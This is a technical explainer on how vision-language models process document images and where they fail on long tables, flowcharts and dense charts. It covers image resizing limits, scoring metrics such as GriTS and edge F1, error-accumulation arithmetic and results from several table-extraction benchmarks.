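# Where large multimodal models fail on long tables, flowcharts and dense charts

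## How a model reads a page and how its reading is scored

Vision-language models (VLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, are AI systems that take images and text as input and write text as output. Companies use them to extract figures from annual reports, turn scanned tables into spreadsheets and convert process diagrams into a form that other software can run. They usually get the answer right on a single clean page. On tables that run over many pages, or on dense charts and flowcharts, they leave out rows, misread values and confuse which box leads to which. To judge these failures, readers need to know how a page is converted into input for the model and how researchers score the output.

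### From page to answer

Suppose an analyst uploads an A4 page of an annual report, with a few paragraphs and a table of revenue by region, and asks what the company earned in Asia in 2025. A PDF consists largely of instructions for drawing letters and lines, so the service that runs the model must first convert the page to a grid of pixels. The analyst can't control the size of that image, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. A scan is already made of pixels and is an easier example to follow in numbers. At 130 dots per inch, a scanned A4 page measures 1075 by 1520 pixels.

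The service may then shrink the image. Claude divides images into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, and each square becomes one "visual token", the term used in Anthropic's *Vision*. The scan needs 39 squares across and 55 down, or 2,145 visual tokens. Claude models before version 4.7 accept at most 1,568 per image, so the service scales the page down to 924 by 1307 pixels, and every digit loses about 14% of its height. The service then adds a thin blank margin to complete the last squares, so the page takes up 33 by 47 squares, or 1,551 tokens. Later Claude models accept up to 4,784 tokens and take the same page at full size. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and by default the service resizes without raising an error.

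OpenAI, by contrast, uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra does not shrink the scan by default and rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 squares. The much older GPT-4o, which published tests still include, reduces the same page to 768 by 1085 pixels. Google instead sets a budget of visual tokens for each page. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 give a PDF page about 560 tokens by default and 1,120 on the high setting, whether the page holds a title and a photograph or a table of eight hundred figures. Google advises that quality on standard documents typically stops improving at 560 tokens, but that may not hold for a table that dense.

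An image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, which a language model takes as input along with ordinary text. *EdgeFlow* (Dou, Hassani and Wei, 2026) explains that many current encoders are Vision Transformers, which treat the picture as a sequence of fixed-size squares and compute the numbers for each square using information from all the others. The grid is laid down without regard to the contents of the page, so a figure such as 1,268 may fall half in one square and half in the next. Dou and colleagues argue that flowchart connections get lost this way, because a thin line or small arrowhead is split across several squares and leaves only a weak trace in the encoder's output. They offer this as background to their method and did not measure it directly. It is consistent with the weaknesses OpenAI lists for its own models, which include small text, counting, and graphs whose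 lines differ only in being solid, dashed or dotted.

The visual tokens and the words of the question form one sequence, which has to fit inside the context window, the largest amount of input and output that a model can handle in one request. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token (a token of text is a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The answer "268 million" takes a few of these steps, while copying out a table with hundreds of rows takes thousands. Each step builds on everything the model has already written, including any mistakes.

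### The text layer

Most PDFs exported from a word processor or a reporting system also contain text that a reader can select and copy. The commercial services pass this text to the model. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude receives each page as an image along with its extracted text, which typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. OpenAI also sends both, and the detail setting described in its *File inputs* changes only the images. Google has included the text since Gemini 3, according to its *Document understanding*.

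A model may therefore be able to answer the analyst's question about Asia without using the image, if 268 appears near "Asia" and "2025" in the text layer. A text layer holds a table's words and numbers but usually doesn't record which cell each belongs to. It may include the labels on a chart's axis, but not the height of an unlabeled bar, and it holds the names in a flowchart's boxes but not the arrows. A scan has no text layer unless someone has run optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into text. One result from *PubTables-v2* (Smock, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of tables from biomedical articles, gives an idea of how much the text layer helps. A small table-reading model scored 0.965 out of 1 with words from the PDF itself and about 0.88 with words from OCR.

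A model sometimes misses a chart or table row because the service handling the file never passed it on, rather than because the model misread it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *PDF support* describes an interface on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, that sends only the extracted text unless the user turns on citations. Without citations, a three-page PDF takes up about 1,000 tokens instead of 7,000, and the model never receives the charts. OpenAI takes only the text from Word and PowerPoint files, and reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet.

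Careful testers therefore state what the model received. In *SynthDocBench*, a test on artificial reports of 24 to 91 pages, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models only page images, without the source text. To stay within every model's limits, they stacked the pages five at a time into vertical strips up to 7,900 pixels tall. Under Anthropic's published rules, a Claude model from before version 4.7 would shrink a strip of that height to 1,568 pixels, leaving each page little more than 310 pixels tall. That is very few pixels for a page of ordinary body text, so a poor score for such a model may reflect the shrinking as much as the model's ability to read.

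### Three tasks

Google lists question answering, extraction into structured formats and transcription as separate uses of its models. This distinction is useful because the same page can be easy for one use and hard for another.

To answer one question, such as the one about Asia, the model has to find the right row and column, read one value and write a few words. It could misread every other cell in the table and still earn full marks.

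Extraction means writing out, in a structured format, everything a table, chart or diagram contains. For a table the format is often HTML, the markup language of web pages; for a flowchart it may be Mermaid, a plain-text notation for diagrams. The model must transcribe every cell correctly, so the output grows with the table. The longest table among the full documents in PubTables-v2 has 579 rows. The model also has to keep the columns aligned from the first row to the last, continue the table across page breaks and follow the format's syntax.

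Describing a figure gives the model the most freedom. "Revenue rose in Europe, and the company entered Asia" is a fair description of the analyst's table, but so are many other sentences. The model can leave out a row it could not read, and an omission that would stand out in an extraction may go unnoticed. A person or another model has to judge whether the description is good enough.

### Scoring answers and values

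Exact-match accuracy is the share of outputs that match the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or transcription. If a model answers three of four questions correctly but gives 286 where the page has 268, it scores 75%. The measure can penalize differences that may not matter. For example, "$268m" doesn't match "268 million" unless the tester first converts both to the same form. When the item being scored is a whole table, one wrong cell among hundreds makes the table count as wrong.

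Researchers often use another language model to grade free-text answers. Verma and colleagues had GPT-5 grade each answer against a reference on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted scores of 6 or more as correct. When they had a Gemini model grade a subset of the answers, the accuracies under the two graders differed by at most 3.5 points. This agreement supports the ranking of the tested models, but both graders may be too lenient, and answers with minor errors can still score 6 and count as correct.

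F1 suits a task with many separate items. Suppose a chart shows ten values and a model lists eight, six of them right. Precision, the share of the listed values that are right, is 6/8 or 0.75. Recall, the share of the true values that the model found, is 6/10 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of correct values divided by the number of listed values plus the number of true values. Here it is 12/(8 + 10), or 0.67. Listing only the most certain values lowers recall and guessing freely lowers precision, so neither can raise F1 much.

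### Scoring tables

F1 treats its items as a loose heap, and that will not do for a table, where 268 is right only in the row for Asia and under 2025. Comparing cells by their absolute position fails for a different reason: one dropped row pushes every later cell out of place, and all of them count as errors. Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2022), in *GriTS*, solved this by first lining up the rows and columns of the two tables. The method keeps them in order, leaves out those without a counterpart and looks for the alignment with the greatest total agreement. Each pair of aligned cells gets a similarity between 0 and 1, and then

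GriTS = 2 × (sum of the similarities) / (cells in the true table + cells in the extracted table).

Finding the best alignment exactly is computationally intractable, but in their tests the uncertainty from using a shortcut never exceeded 0.0005 on average. Let the analyst's table be this one, for a company with no Asian business before 2025:

| Region | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 412 | 387 |
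| Asia | 268 | |

A model that shifts 268 one cell to the right, under 2024, gets both the cell it emptied and the cell it filled wrong. Seven of the nine cells match, so GriTS is 14/18, or 0.78. A model that drops the whole row for Europe scores slightly higher, at 12/15, or 0.80. A model that reads 412 as 417 scores 0.96, because the version of GriTS for text content gives partial credit for the two digits out of three that agree. Partial credit is sensible for a long cell with a missing hyphen. It is misleading for a set of accounts, since a table of three-digit figures with one wrong digit in every tenth cell would still score about 0.97.

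The original GriTS metric compares one extracted table with one true table. For pages and documents with several tables, PubTables-v2 pairs extracted tables with true ones to maximize the total score, and weights each table by its number of cells, so long tables count for more.

An older measure, TEDS (tree edit distance similarity), compares the HTML of two tables as trees and measures how much editing would turn one into the other. Unlike GriTS, it accounts for how column headers are marked and penalizes missing rows differently from missing columns. The two scores can differ widely for the same output. On long and wide tables cropped from their pages, SmolDocling, a small document model with 256 million parameters, scored 0.19 by GriTS and 0.59 by TEDS. Part of that gap may come from the weighting, since TEDS gives every table equal weight, whatever its size. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.92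 by GriTS and 0.90 by TEDS on the same tables but got every cell right in only 16% of them, which is the more relevant figure for someone who needs a table without errors.

### Scoring flowcharts

The boxes of a flowchart and the connections between them get separate F1 scores. Suppose a chart has five boxes in a chain, Receive, Check, Approve, Pay and Archive, with four arrows between them. A model copies every label correctly but draws the third arrow from Pay to Approve. Node F1, the score for the boxes, is 1. Edge F1, the score for the connections, is 0.75, because three of the model's four arrows are in the original and three of the original's four are in the output. Dou and colleagues also score paths, because the engineers they work with at Huawei derive test cases from complete routes through a chart. A route counts only if every box on it comes in the right order. The reversed arrow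 breaks the chart's only route, so Path F1 is 0.

In EdgeFlow, Edge F1 depends on reading as well as topology (which elements connect to which, and in what direction), because an arrow counts only if the labels of both its boxes match letter for letter. Misreading "Approve" would make one box and two arrows count as wrong, and Edge F1 would fall to 0.50 even if every line were in the right place. PubTables-v2 applies Edge F1 to the links between a table and its caption or footer and matches elements by their position on the page, so Edge F1 scores from different tests are not necessarily comparable.

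The number of points an error takes off the score also doesn't reflect how much damage the error does. In one example from Dou and colleagues, the model Qwen3-VL-32B missed the arrow from the end of a loop back to its start, so the process in its output runs once and stops. The chart has nine arrows, so if everything else were correct, the Edge F1 would still be 0.94.

### Beyond the single page

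DocVQA, a 2021 test with 50,000 questions on 12,767 single-page documents, was long a standard measure of how well models read, but it no longer separates them. In scores that Verma and colleagues compiled in 2026, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 96.5% and InternVL3-78B 95.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 92% and 93.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, scored 93.7%, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on the long reports in SynthDocBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 8% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73%. Newer tests use longer documents and denser figures because single-page questions don't reveal differences of that size.

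### Kinds of failure

Six kinds of error recur in tests on tables, charts and diagrams:

- Omission: the output lacks a row, value or box that the page contains.
- Invented value: the output has a figure with no counterpart on the page, such as a number in the blank cell for Asia in 2024.
- Misread value: the model finds the right place and gets the content wrong, as with 417 for 412.
- Misaligned row or column: the value is correct and stands in the wrong cell. Cells that span several rows invite this error; in one table that Smock and colleagues examined, Gemini 3.1 Pro split such cells into separate filled and blank ones.
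- Lost or reversed connection: an arrow is missing, points the wrong way or joins the wrong boxes.
- Broken output format: the output violates the syntax of the format, and other software cannot read it. This happened to SmolDocling on 958 of 7,680 single pages in PubTables-v2.

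## What arithmetic predicts about long tables and small print

Some of these failures follow from the size of the page and the length of the answer, so simple arithmetic is enough to estimate when to expect them. Tests can contradict these estimates.

### Small print

A US letter page at 144 dots per inch is 1,224 by 1,584 pixels. Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one visual token each, so the page needs 44 squares across and 57 down, or 2,508 tokens. Eight-point type, common in footnotes and financial tables, takes up 8/72 of an inch, or 16 pixels at this resolution. A digit fills about 70% of that height, or about 11 pixels.

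Suppose a tester stacks five such pages in one image, as Verma and colleagues did. The strip is 7,920 pixels tall, just under Anthropic's limit of 8,000. If the service shrinks the long side to 2,000 pixels, the digit ends up slightly less than 3 pixels tall. An 8 has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so it needs at least five rows of pixels. In three rows it differs from a 3, a 6 or a 0 only in shades of gray, if at all.

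Anthropic and OpenAI publish their limits, so the same calculation can be done for particular models. The last two columns give the 8-point digit's height in pixels.

| Model and setting | Limit per image | One page | Five stacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,568 pixels a side, 1,568 tokens | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels a side, 4,784 tokens | 11.2 | 3.6 |
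| GPT-4o | 2,048 pixels a side, short side 768 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 2,048 pixels a side, 2,500 squares | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5, default | 6,000 pixels a side, 10,000 squares | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 65,535 pixels a side, 2,500 squares | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 65,535 pixels a side, 30,000 squares | 11.2 | 11.2 |

So 2,000 pixels is realistic for several models still included in published tests, but not for OpenAI's newest. A user who picks "high" for GPT-6 Astra expecting more detail gets about half the default height on the strip.

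Google sets its limits in tokens, not pixels, so they determine how many tokens each table cell gets but not the height of a digit. Gemini 3 and 4 use 1,120 tokens for a separate image by default and at most 2,240. Five pages stacked in one image get 224 tokens each by default, while the same pages in a PDF get 560 each. If each page holds a table of 50 rows and 8 columns, the stacked image has about one token for every two cells and the PDF has 1.4 tokens per cell. Claude 4.7 has six tokens per cell for a single page. A token can encode more than one digit, but each token in the stacked image has to encode much more.

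Sending the pages separately avoids the problem. Claude accepts up to 600 images per request, or 100 on models with a 200,000-token context window, and OpenAI accepts 1,500. For requests with more than 20 images, Anthropic applies a stricter size limit and advises keeping both sides of each image within 3,000 pixels. In October 2025 that limit was still 2,000 pixels. A single letter page at 144 dots per inch fits within either size.

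### Thin lines and arrowheads

Dou and colleagues blame lost flowchart connections on cuts at the borders between squares, and such cuts are common. A 10-by-10-pixel arrowhead fits inside a 28-pixel square in 19 of 28 horizontal positions and 19 of 28 vertical ones, so if placed at random it stays whole only 46% of the time. A horizontal connector 700 pixels long runs through at least 25 squares and, if it is two pixels thick, covers 7% of each.

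By the same calculation, the grid also cuts about half of all 11-pixel digits, yet models read digits well, so a cut does not necessarily make a mark unreadable. A more likely reason that connectors are harder is that they span more squares. A digit of this size touches at most four squares, but the model has to follow a connector through all 25 to tell which boxes it joins. If the model had a 99% chance of getting each step from one square to the next right, it would reach the correct box 79% of the time, and at every crossing it could follow the wrong line.

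An experiment by Dou and colleagues also suggests that the borders between squares are not the main problem. They gave Qwen3-VL-32B a second image of each flowchart that showed only outlines. On 52 industrial charts, which have more visual noise than artificial ones, Edge F1 rose from 49% to 66%, but Node F1 rose by as much. On clean artificial charts with twice as many boxes, Edge F1 was already 89% and rose only 1.5 points. The second image is also divided into squares that cut its lines, so it probably helped because the outlines stand out from the noise.

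Shrinking the image is a more certain way to lose a line. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of an image 6,000 pixels wide and tall, the size of a large process diagram. GPT-5.6 rejects it at full resolution, and on the "high" setting the service reduces it to 1,600 pixels a side, or 2,500 squares, which shrinks a connector three pixels thick to less than one pixel.

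### Copying sixteen thousand cells

Even when every digit is legible, a long answer gives the model many chances to make a mistake. A 40-page table with 50 rows and 8 columns per page has 16,000 cells. If a model copies each cell correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it makes 16,000 × (1 − *p*) errors on average, and the chance of a flawless copy is *p*¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

| Accuracy per cell | Average errors in the table | Chance that one page is flawless | Chance that the table is flawless |
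|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 160 | 2% | practically none |
| 99.9% | 16 | 67% | 1 in 9 million |
| 99.99% | 1.6 | 96% | 20% |
| 99.999% | 0.16 | 99.6% | 85% |

To have an even chance of copying a table of about 16,000 cells without a mistake, a model must average no more than about one wrong cell in 23,000. Scores that average over cells barely reflect a few errors, so a copy with 16 wrong cells would still get a GriTS of at least 0.999.

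The same argument has long been made about language models in general. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates it with a 1% error rate per token, at which only 37% of 100-token outputs would be correct, and then disputes it. Models write coherent texts of many pages, which would be impossible if every token carried the same risk. The paper argues that errors matter at a few key tokens, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. That is a good objection for prose, but it is weaker for tables. The commas and tags between cells are predictable, but the figures mostly aren't. Nothing in the rows above reveals that Asia earned 268, so the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the table's size.

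### When one error leads to another

The assumption that cells fail independently doesn't affect the average number of errors in the table above, but it heavily affects the chance of a flawless copy. Suppose the model still gets one cell in a thousand wrong, but errors always affect a whole row of eight cells. The average is still 16 wrong cells, but the chance of a flawless table rises from 1 in 9 million to 14%. If errors affect whole pages, say because a few scans are unreadable, the chance is 96%.

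Real errors probably cluster. With the outline images, Qwen3-VL-32B reached an Edge F1 of 66% and a Path F1 of 29% on the industrial charts of Dou and colleagues, which have 11 boxes on average. If arrows failed independently, even a four-arrow route would be entirely correct only about 19% of the time. F1 is not quite a probability, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the errors were concentrated in some of the charts.

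Dependence can also make things worse. If a model drops a complete row, including its label, eight cells are missing and GriTS lines up the rest correctly. If it keeps the label but skips the figures, it may put the next row's figures beside that label and continue one row off, leaving every later figure beside the wrong label. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping like this at each row and never recovered, it would get 0.3% of the rows wrong on average in a 50-row table and 9% in a 2,000-row table. A header repeated on every page might let the model find its place again, which would limit the errors to one page.

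A subtler effect is that the model's own mistakes, which remain in its context, may make further ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple recurrence. The chance of failure at step *t* is a base rate *q* plus a coefficient *c* times the sum of all earlier failure chances, which works out to

failure chance at step *t* = *q* × (1 + *c*)<sup>*t* − 1</sup>.

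With a base rate of one in a thousand and *c* at one in ten thousand, the last of the 16,000 cells is five times as likely to be wrong as the first, and the table has about 40 errors instead of the 16 expected from the base rate alone. These values are illustrative. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

There is some evidence that per-item error rates rise with output length. *LongProc* (2025) tested language models on long, text-only procedural tasks. If each entry had the same chance of being wrong, the logarithm of accuracy would fall in a straight line as the output grew. The paper extended that line from results at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and most models scored below the line on longer outputs. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it on two of the tasks. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

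If later items are harder because they come later, splitting the job should help. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, worked out by how much. Let the expected error rise by at least *a* with each arrow the model writes down, and divide *m* arrows into groups of *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with a fresh start for each group. The number of errors then falls by at least

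(*a* / 2) × (*m*² − the sum of the squared group sizes).

If the chance of an error rises by 0.001 with each arrow in the output and resets at the start of each group, splitting 24 arrows into groups of six prevents an average of 0.2 errors. Splitting 240 arrows the same way prevents 28, so the gain should be large only for long outputs.

Guo and colleagues used diagrams averaging 23 arrows and had models list the boxes first, then the arrows leaving about three boxes at a time. With this method, GPT-5.6's Edge F1 fell from 81.1% to 77.1%. Its Node F1 stayed at 97%, so the list of boxes did not cause the drop. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on such diagrams improved from 80.0% to 91.6%. Either GPT-5.6's accuracy does not decline over so short an output, or the model does worse when it can't consider all the arrows together.

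He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, also found that asking for all the values at once did not reduce accuracy. They tested 50 charts, each with and without printed values. Without printed values, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 7.2% on average when it filled in the whole table and by 7.4% when it answered one value at a time. With printed values, the errors were 1.3% and 1.8%. Charts like these need far fewer values than a 40-page table, although in a larger set of charts He and colleagues did find that values later in the output were less accurate.

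### What a model can do about it

The 99.9% figure is an assumption. We can't tell from arithmetic whether a given model is at 99% or 99.999%. On the 40-page table, a model at 99% would get 160 cells wrong, while one at 99.999% would probably get none wrong.

The arithmetic also can't predict how well a model compensates for small print. A digit three pixels tall does no harm if the text layer contains the same number. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends full resolution for tiny text and describes giving the model a code tool to crop and enlarge parts of the page before it answers. Cropping before the service shrinks the image preserves pixels that would otherwise be lost, but it takes more steps. A model could also add up a column and compare the result with the printed total, which would catch most misread figures but not two rows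 with their values swapped.

### Predictions

The arithmetic predicts that longer input does little harm at first. If the service handles each page separately, the fortieth page is as sharp as the first, and a question about one cell should be no harder to answer. The limit is the context window. On a Claude model from before version 4.7, 40 letter pages of this size take about 60,000 visual tokens, and the text layer adds 60,000 to 120,000. Copying the table at three tokens per cell takes another 48,000. The total is 168,000 to 228,000 tokens, which may not fit in a window of 200,000. Anthropic warns that dense PDFs can fill the window before they reach the page limit. If accuracy on single questions drops well before the window fills, the model may be picking the wrong page or row from among many similar ones; blurred print does not explain the drop.

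The share of tables copied without error should fall steeply as tables grow, even for a very accurate model. If errors are independent, the share of correct cells should stay level. If that share falls too, the model is losing track of its position in the table or its earlier mistakes are causing new ones, and requesting a smaller part of the table at a time should help. Length limits may also cut off the output before either effect matters much.

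Small print should affect accuracy differently from crowded lines. Accuracy on digits should hold until they are only about five pixels tall and then drop sharply, and a larger image should restore it. Accuracy on connectors should decline more gradually as the lines get longer and cross more often. A larger image should help less with connectors, because the model has to follow each line through more squares and the lines still cross just as often.

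## Tests on tables within a page and across pages

Tests on real tables partly support the prediction that error-free copies become rarer as tables grow, but models also fail in ways that have little to do with size.

### How PubTables-v2 finds tables that continue

PubTables-v2, released in December 2025, was the first large public collection to include tables that run over several pages. Transcribing thousands of them by hand would have been very slow, so Smock and colleagues used biomedical articles from the PubMed archive, which are available both as PDFs and as marked-up files containing the tables. A program aligns the text of the two versions to determine which words on the page belong to which cell. For a table split across pages, a detection model first marks everything that looks like a table on each page. The program then joins the text of the marked regions on consecutive pages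 and checks whether the result matches a table in the marked-up file.

The two versions of a table must differ by less than 2% of their text on average, and no cell may differ by more than 20%. If any table fails, the whole article is excluded. This guarantees that the ground truth has no missing tables, which would make a correct extraction look invented. The filter may remove articles with unusual tables, such as those with formulas in their cells, and so make the test easier than PubMed as a whole.

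The collection has three levels, and the tables in them differ in more than the amount of surrounding text:

| | Cropped tables | Single pages | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 136,000 | 548,000 | 25,000 |
| Median rows | 33 | 9 | 17 |
| Median cells | 152 | 42 | 66 |
| Share with merged cells | 80% | 45% | 48% |

The cropped tables all have at least 30 rows or 12 columns. Each of the 9,172 full documents has at least one table that continues on another page or in the next column of the same page. Of the 9,492 tables that cross a page break, 82% cover two pages and only 17 cover ten or more, so results on "multi-page tables" mostly reflect tables with a single page break.

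### Scores at the three levels

The revised version of PubTables-v2 tests three frontier models from early 2026 and several small document models, such as dots.ocr, which has 3 billion parameters. It also tests TATR, a 28-million-parameter model that finds only rows, columns and cells and takes the words from the PDF or from OCR. Smock, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended TATR to whole pages in *POTATR*. TATR and POTATR are the only models here that were trained on PubTables-v2. The table gives GriTS for content and, in brackets, the share of tables that exactly match the ground truth. For these scores, TATR and POTATR used words from the PDF.

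| Model | Cropped tables | Single pages | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.924 (16%) | 0.942 (35%) | 0.931 (20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.895 (11%) | 0.911 (27%) | 0.908 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.878 (10%) | 0.910 (21%) | 0.885 (16%) |
| dots.ocr | 0.801 (6%) | 0.899 (19%) | 0.577 (12%) |
| TATR | 0.980 (69%) | | |
| POTATR | | 0.965 (64%) | 0.671 (20%) |

Gemini's GriTS is only slightly lower on the long and wide tables than on ordinary pages, but its share of flawless tables drops from 35% to 16%. A drop was predicted, but it would be much larger if errors were independent. A model that copies 42 cells without a mistake 35% of the time would then copy 152 cells without a mistake only about 2% of the time. These cell counts are medians, which represent whole collections only roughly, but the gap between 16% and 2% suggests that errors cluster in some tables or that cells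 in big tables are easier to get right.

A table can fail the exact-match test over a difference as small as an "a" in place of the Greek letter α, so the low figures don't mean that most of the tables are useless. Gemini got the layout entirely right in 45% of the cropped tables, but nearly two thirds of those had at least one difference in the text. With its layouts unchanged, TATR's share of exact matches falls from 69% to 2% when the words come from the OCR program docTR.

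### Page by page, with a step that joins the parts

Gemini leads dots.ocr by 0.354 on full documents, the largest gap Smock and colleagues report between frontier and small models. The gap reflects more than reading ability, because Gemini received whole documents, while dots.ocr received one page at a time and could not return a table that crosses a page break. If dots.ocr copied a 100-row table perfectly but as two 50-row tables, it would score only about one half. The scoring matches each true table with at most one extracted table, so 50 rows would count as missing and the unmatched extracted table would count as surplus.

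To supply the missing step, Smock and colleagues trained an image classifier that takes two consecutive pages side by side and predicts whether the last table on the first continues on the second. It finds 99.5% of the continuations, and 98.7% of those it predicts are real. When it predicts a continuation and the two parts have the same number of columns, a program stacks them into one table. This step raises dots.ocr's score from 0.577 to 0.750, so the missing join accounted for about half of Gemini's lead over dots.ocr. POTATR's score rises from 0.671 to 0.835. Smock and colleagues attribute the rest of POTATR's gap to tables split between two columns of one page, which the joining step ignores, and to poorer extraction on a kind of page absent from its training data.

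Joining helps less when a table must be free of errors. The share of exact matches stays at 12% for dots.ocr and rises from 20% to 22% for POTATR, slightly above Gemini's share and below Claude's 25%. Neither paper ran a frontier model page by page with the joining step, so it is unclear whether Gemini benefits from seeing the whole document or just reads tables more accurately.

The classifier occasionally joins tables that don't belong together. In one example, a table ends low on one page and a separate table with similar content begins on the next. Both versions of the classifier treated the second table as a continuation of the first. Both versions failed on only 16 of the 1,862 pairs of pages, but all the pairs came from biomedical articles, whose layouts may make continuations easier to recognize than those of company reports.

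### Tables fused, missed or repeated without end

*Zero-Shot Table Extraction in Business Documents* (Thomas, Coustaty and colleagues, 2026) sorts extraction errors, which scores alone don't describe, into missed tables, tables merged or split, confusion between header and body, and wrong cell structure. It tests GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on two collections of business documents. Without special training, the VLMs recovered table structure well, but detectors trained for the purpose were better at finding tables on cluttered pages and marking their exact borders.

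PubTables-v2 reports errors by small models released in 2025. Granite-Vision, with 2 billion parameters, never returned more than one table per page. When two tables of similar size stood close together, it sometimes merged most of both into one. It also produced a table on 64% of the pages that had none. On pages with one table split between two columns, dots.ocr returned too many tables 94% of the time. None of the seven small models copied any of the 64 split tables correctly.

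Models can fail even on short documents. The shortest one in the test set has two pages of names arranged like a table. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the names as separate paragraphs, then repeated the last one until it hit its output limit. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly arranged the first page in three columns but ignored the second. On a four-page document, both models got stuck in loops. Smock and colleagues looked at only a few documents with the larger model, and they did not count such failures in frontier models.

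Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger commercial model, also left out entire tables. *Benchmarking PDF Parsers on Table Extraction with LLM-based Semantic Evaluation* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tested 21 programs and models on 451 tables from scientific papers, placed on 100 artificial pages. Gemini 3 Flash graded each extracted table from 0 to 10. Claude averaged 7.0, mostly because it often omitted tables; the ones it included were nearly perfect. GPT-5 mini averaged 7.1, but it made partial errors in many tables. Someone checking the output can spot a missing table much more easily than a wrong figure, so Claude's failures are less harmful for many purposes.

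### Merged cells, headers and missing lines

Merged cells often cause errors. Suppose the analyst's revenue table lists two products for each region, with "Europe" printed once in a cell that spans both rows. If the model writes "Europe" beside the first product and leaves a blank beside the second, a person can still guess what the blank means, but a program that filters by region will miss the second product. The output format can lead to this mistake. Markdown, unlike HTML, cannot express a cell that spans two rows, so a model writing Markdown has to repeat the label or leave a gap.

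The effect of merged cells depends on the model. Horn and Keuper divided their tables into simple grids, tables with a few merged cells and tables with complicated merging or nesting. From the simplest group to the most complex, GLM-4.5V's score fell from 9.2 to 7.0 and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 9.2 to 7.7, while Gemini 3 Flash's went from 9.5 to 9.6. Gemini was grading its own work, which may have raised its score, but on a separate sample its grades had a correlation of 0.93 with those of three human raters, against 0.70 for the GriTS metric. When Horn and Keuper inspected the Gemini 3 models' output, they still found misplaced merged cells and values tied to the wrong headers.

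Multi-level headers are fragile for a related reason. A table might have "Revenue" above two columns for 2025 and 2024, and "Profit" above two more. If the model drops the upper level, two columns are labeled 2025 with nothing to distinguish them. Combining the levels into one row, with headers such as "Revenue 2025" and "Profit 2025", would preserve the meaning, but GriTS and TEDS may penalize this layout change more than a lost decimal point that turns 1.12 into 112.

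Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) designed a measure for this problem in *ParseBench*. It treats each row as a record whose values are labelled by their column headers, and counts a value as correct only if both the value and its header are right. In the small table with revenue of 412 and 387 for Europe and 268 and a blank for Asia, suppose the model swaps the headings 2025 and 2024, so that every figure belongs to the wrong year. GriTS still gives 0.94, because only two cells differ, each by one digit. The record measure gives 0.33, because only the region names remain correct. If the model instead moves the whole columns, headings included, the record measure gives full marks and the GriTS score drops to 0.67. ParseBench averages the two measures, except for tables whose headers don't fit the record structure.

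ParseBench has 503 pages with tables, more than half of them from insurance filings. On these pages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.2 and GPT-5 Mini scored 69.8. These were cheap models run with little or no reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence of how well each company's best model would do. LlamaIndex, which created ParseBench, sells a document parser, and one version of that parser came first with 90.7.

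A model can read a header correctly and still miscount the rows. *TABVERSE* (2026) describes models that count the header as a data row when asked for a cell's position, so they report every position one row off.

In a borderless table, only white space separates the columns. If the analyst's table had no lines, the model could tell that Asia's 268 belongs to 2025 only from its horizontal position, and a small misjudgment would put the number in the blank cell beside it. *INDOTABVQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indonesian documents, reports that models invent relationships between cells more often when borders are missing. It also found twice as many errors on tables with merged cells, nested headers or irregular layouts. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of MinerU, a document parser, often complain about borderless tables. On the paper's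 test of 916 difficult real tables, the specialized model MinerU2.5-Pro scored 85.0 out of 100 on TEDS. Its worst result, 78.1, was on the 52 tables whose structure is only implied.

### Does accuracy fall as the number of cells rises?

Smock and colleagues sorted the single pages by number of table cells and found no general decline in GriTS as the number rose. The frontier models did somewhat better on the fullest pages, although they had to write more. The POTATR paper suggests that a page filled by a large table has a more uniform layout, which offsets the added risk of a longer output. The POTATR model, which predicts all rows and columns at once, did best on tables of the most common size.

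No table in the single-page collection has more than 33 rows or 15 columns, so the finding was not tested on anything close to a table of 16,000 cells.

The data within PubTables-v2 give some support for the explanation. The typical single-page table has 4 merged cells among 42, or about 10%, and the typical cropped table has 8 among 152, or about 5%. The larger cropped tables are therefore more regular per cell. But all three frontier models score 0.015 to 0.033 lower on them, so regularity does not fully make up for whatever else makes them harder.

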